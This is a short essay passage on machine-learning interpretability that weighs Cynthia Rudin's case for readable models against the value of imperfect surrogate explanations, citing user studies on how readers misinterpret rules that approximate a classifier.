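In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, it could replace the model. If it disagrees on some inputs, it is wrong about the model there, and users usually can't tell which inputs those are.

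The part about perfect agreement is convincing as advice on what to deploy. But it sets too weak a standard for explanation, because even perfect agreement does not show that the rule describes the network's steps.

A rule that agrees imperfectly with the network can still be useful if its error and scope are known. The tree in the study by Rawshan and colleagues was wrong about one case in ten, yet people predicted the network better with it than without it. Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the question. The rule "brake if and only if c" has a 1% error rate in the traffic log, which is good enough to estimate how fast the brakes will wear, but it misses every pedestrian. The evidence that small errors are harmless to readers is also incomplete. Baer and colleagues could not determine whether an overlap of 85% was worse than full overlap, and their results are compatible with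 anything from no loss to a loss of about 15 percentage points.

The reply also assumes that readers will stay within the stated scope. In the bail study, the rules that left out race and gender matched at least 97% of the classifier's decisions, and the students had read a warning that the rules were only correlational. Most of them still took the absence of race from the rules as evidence about the classifier. Even an accurate error rate for outputs doesn't show why the classifier made its decisions. Lombrozo's results suggest that specific information may work better than a general warning. For example, an analyst could print "r or p" and "c or p" side by side and note that both fit every recorded moment, though none of these studies tested that.

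Rudin's remedy is to use the rule itself as the model, which removes the gap between them but does not make readers more careful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's workings were no better at following it when it was right and were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.
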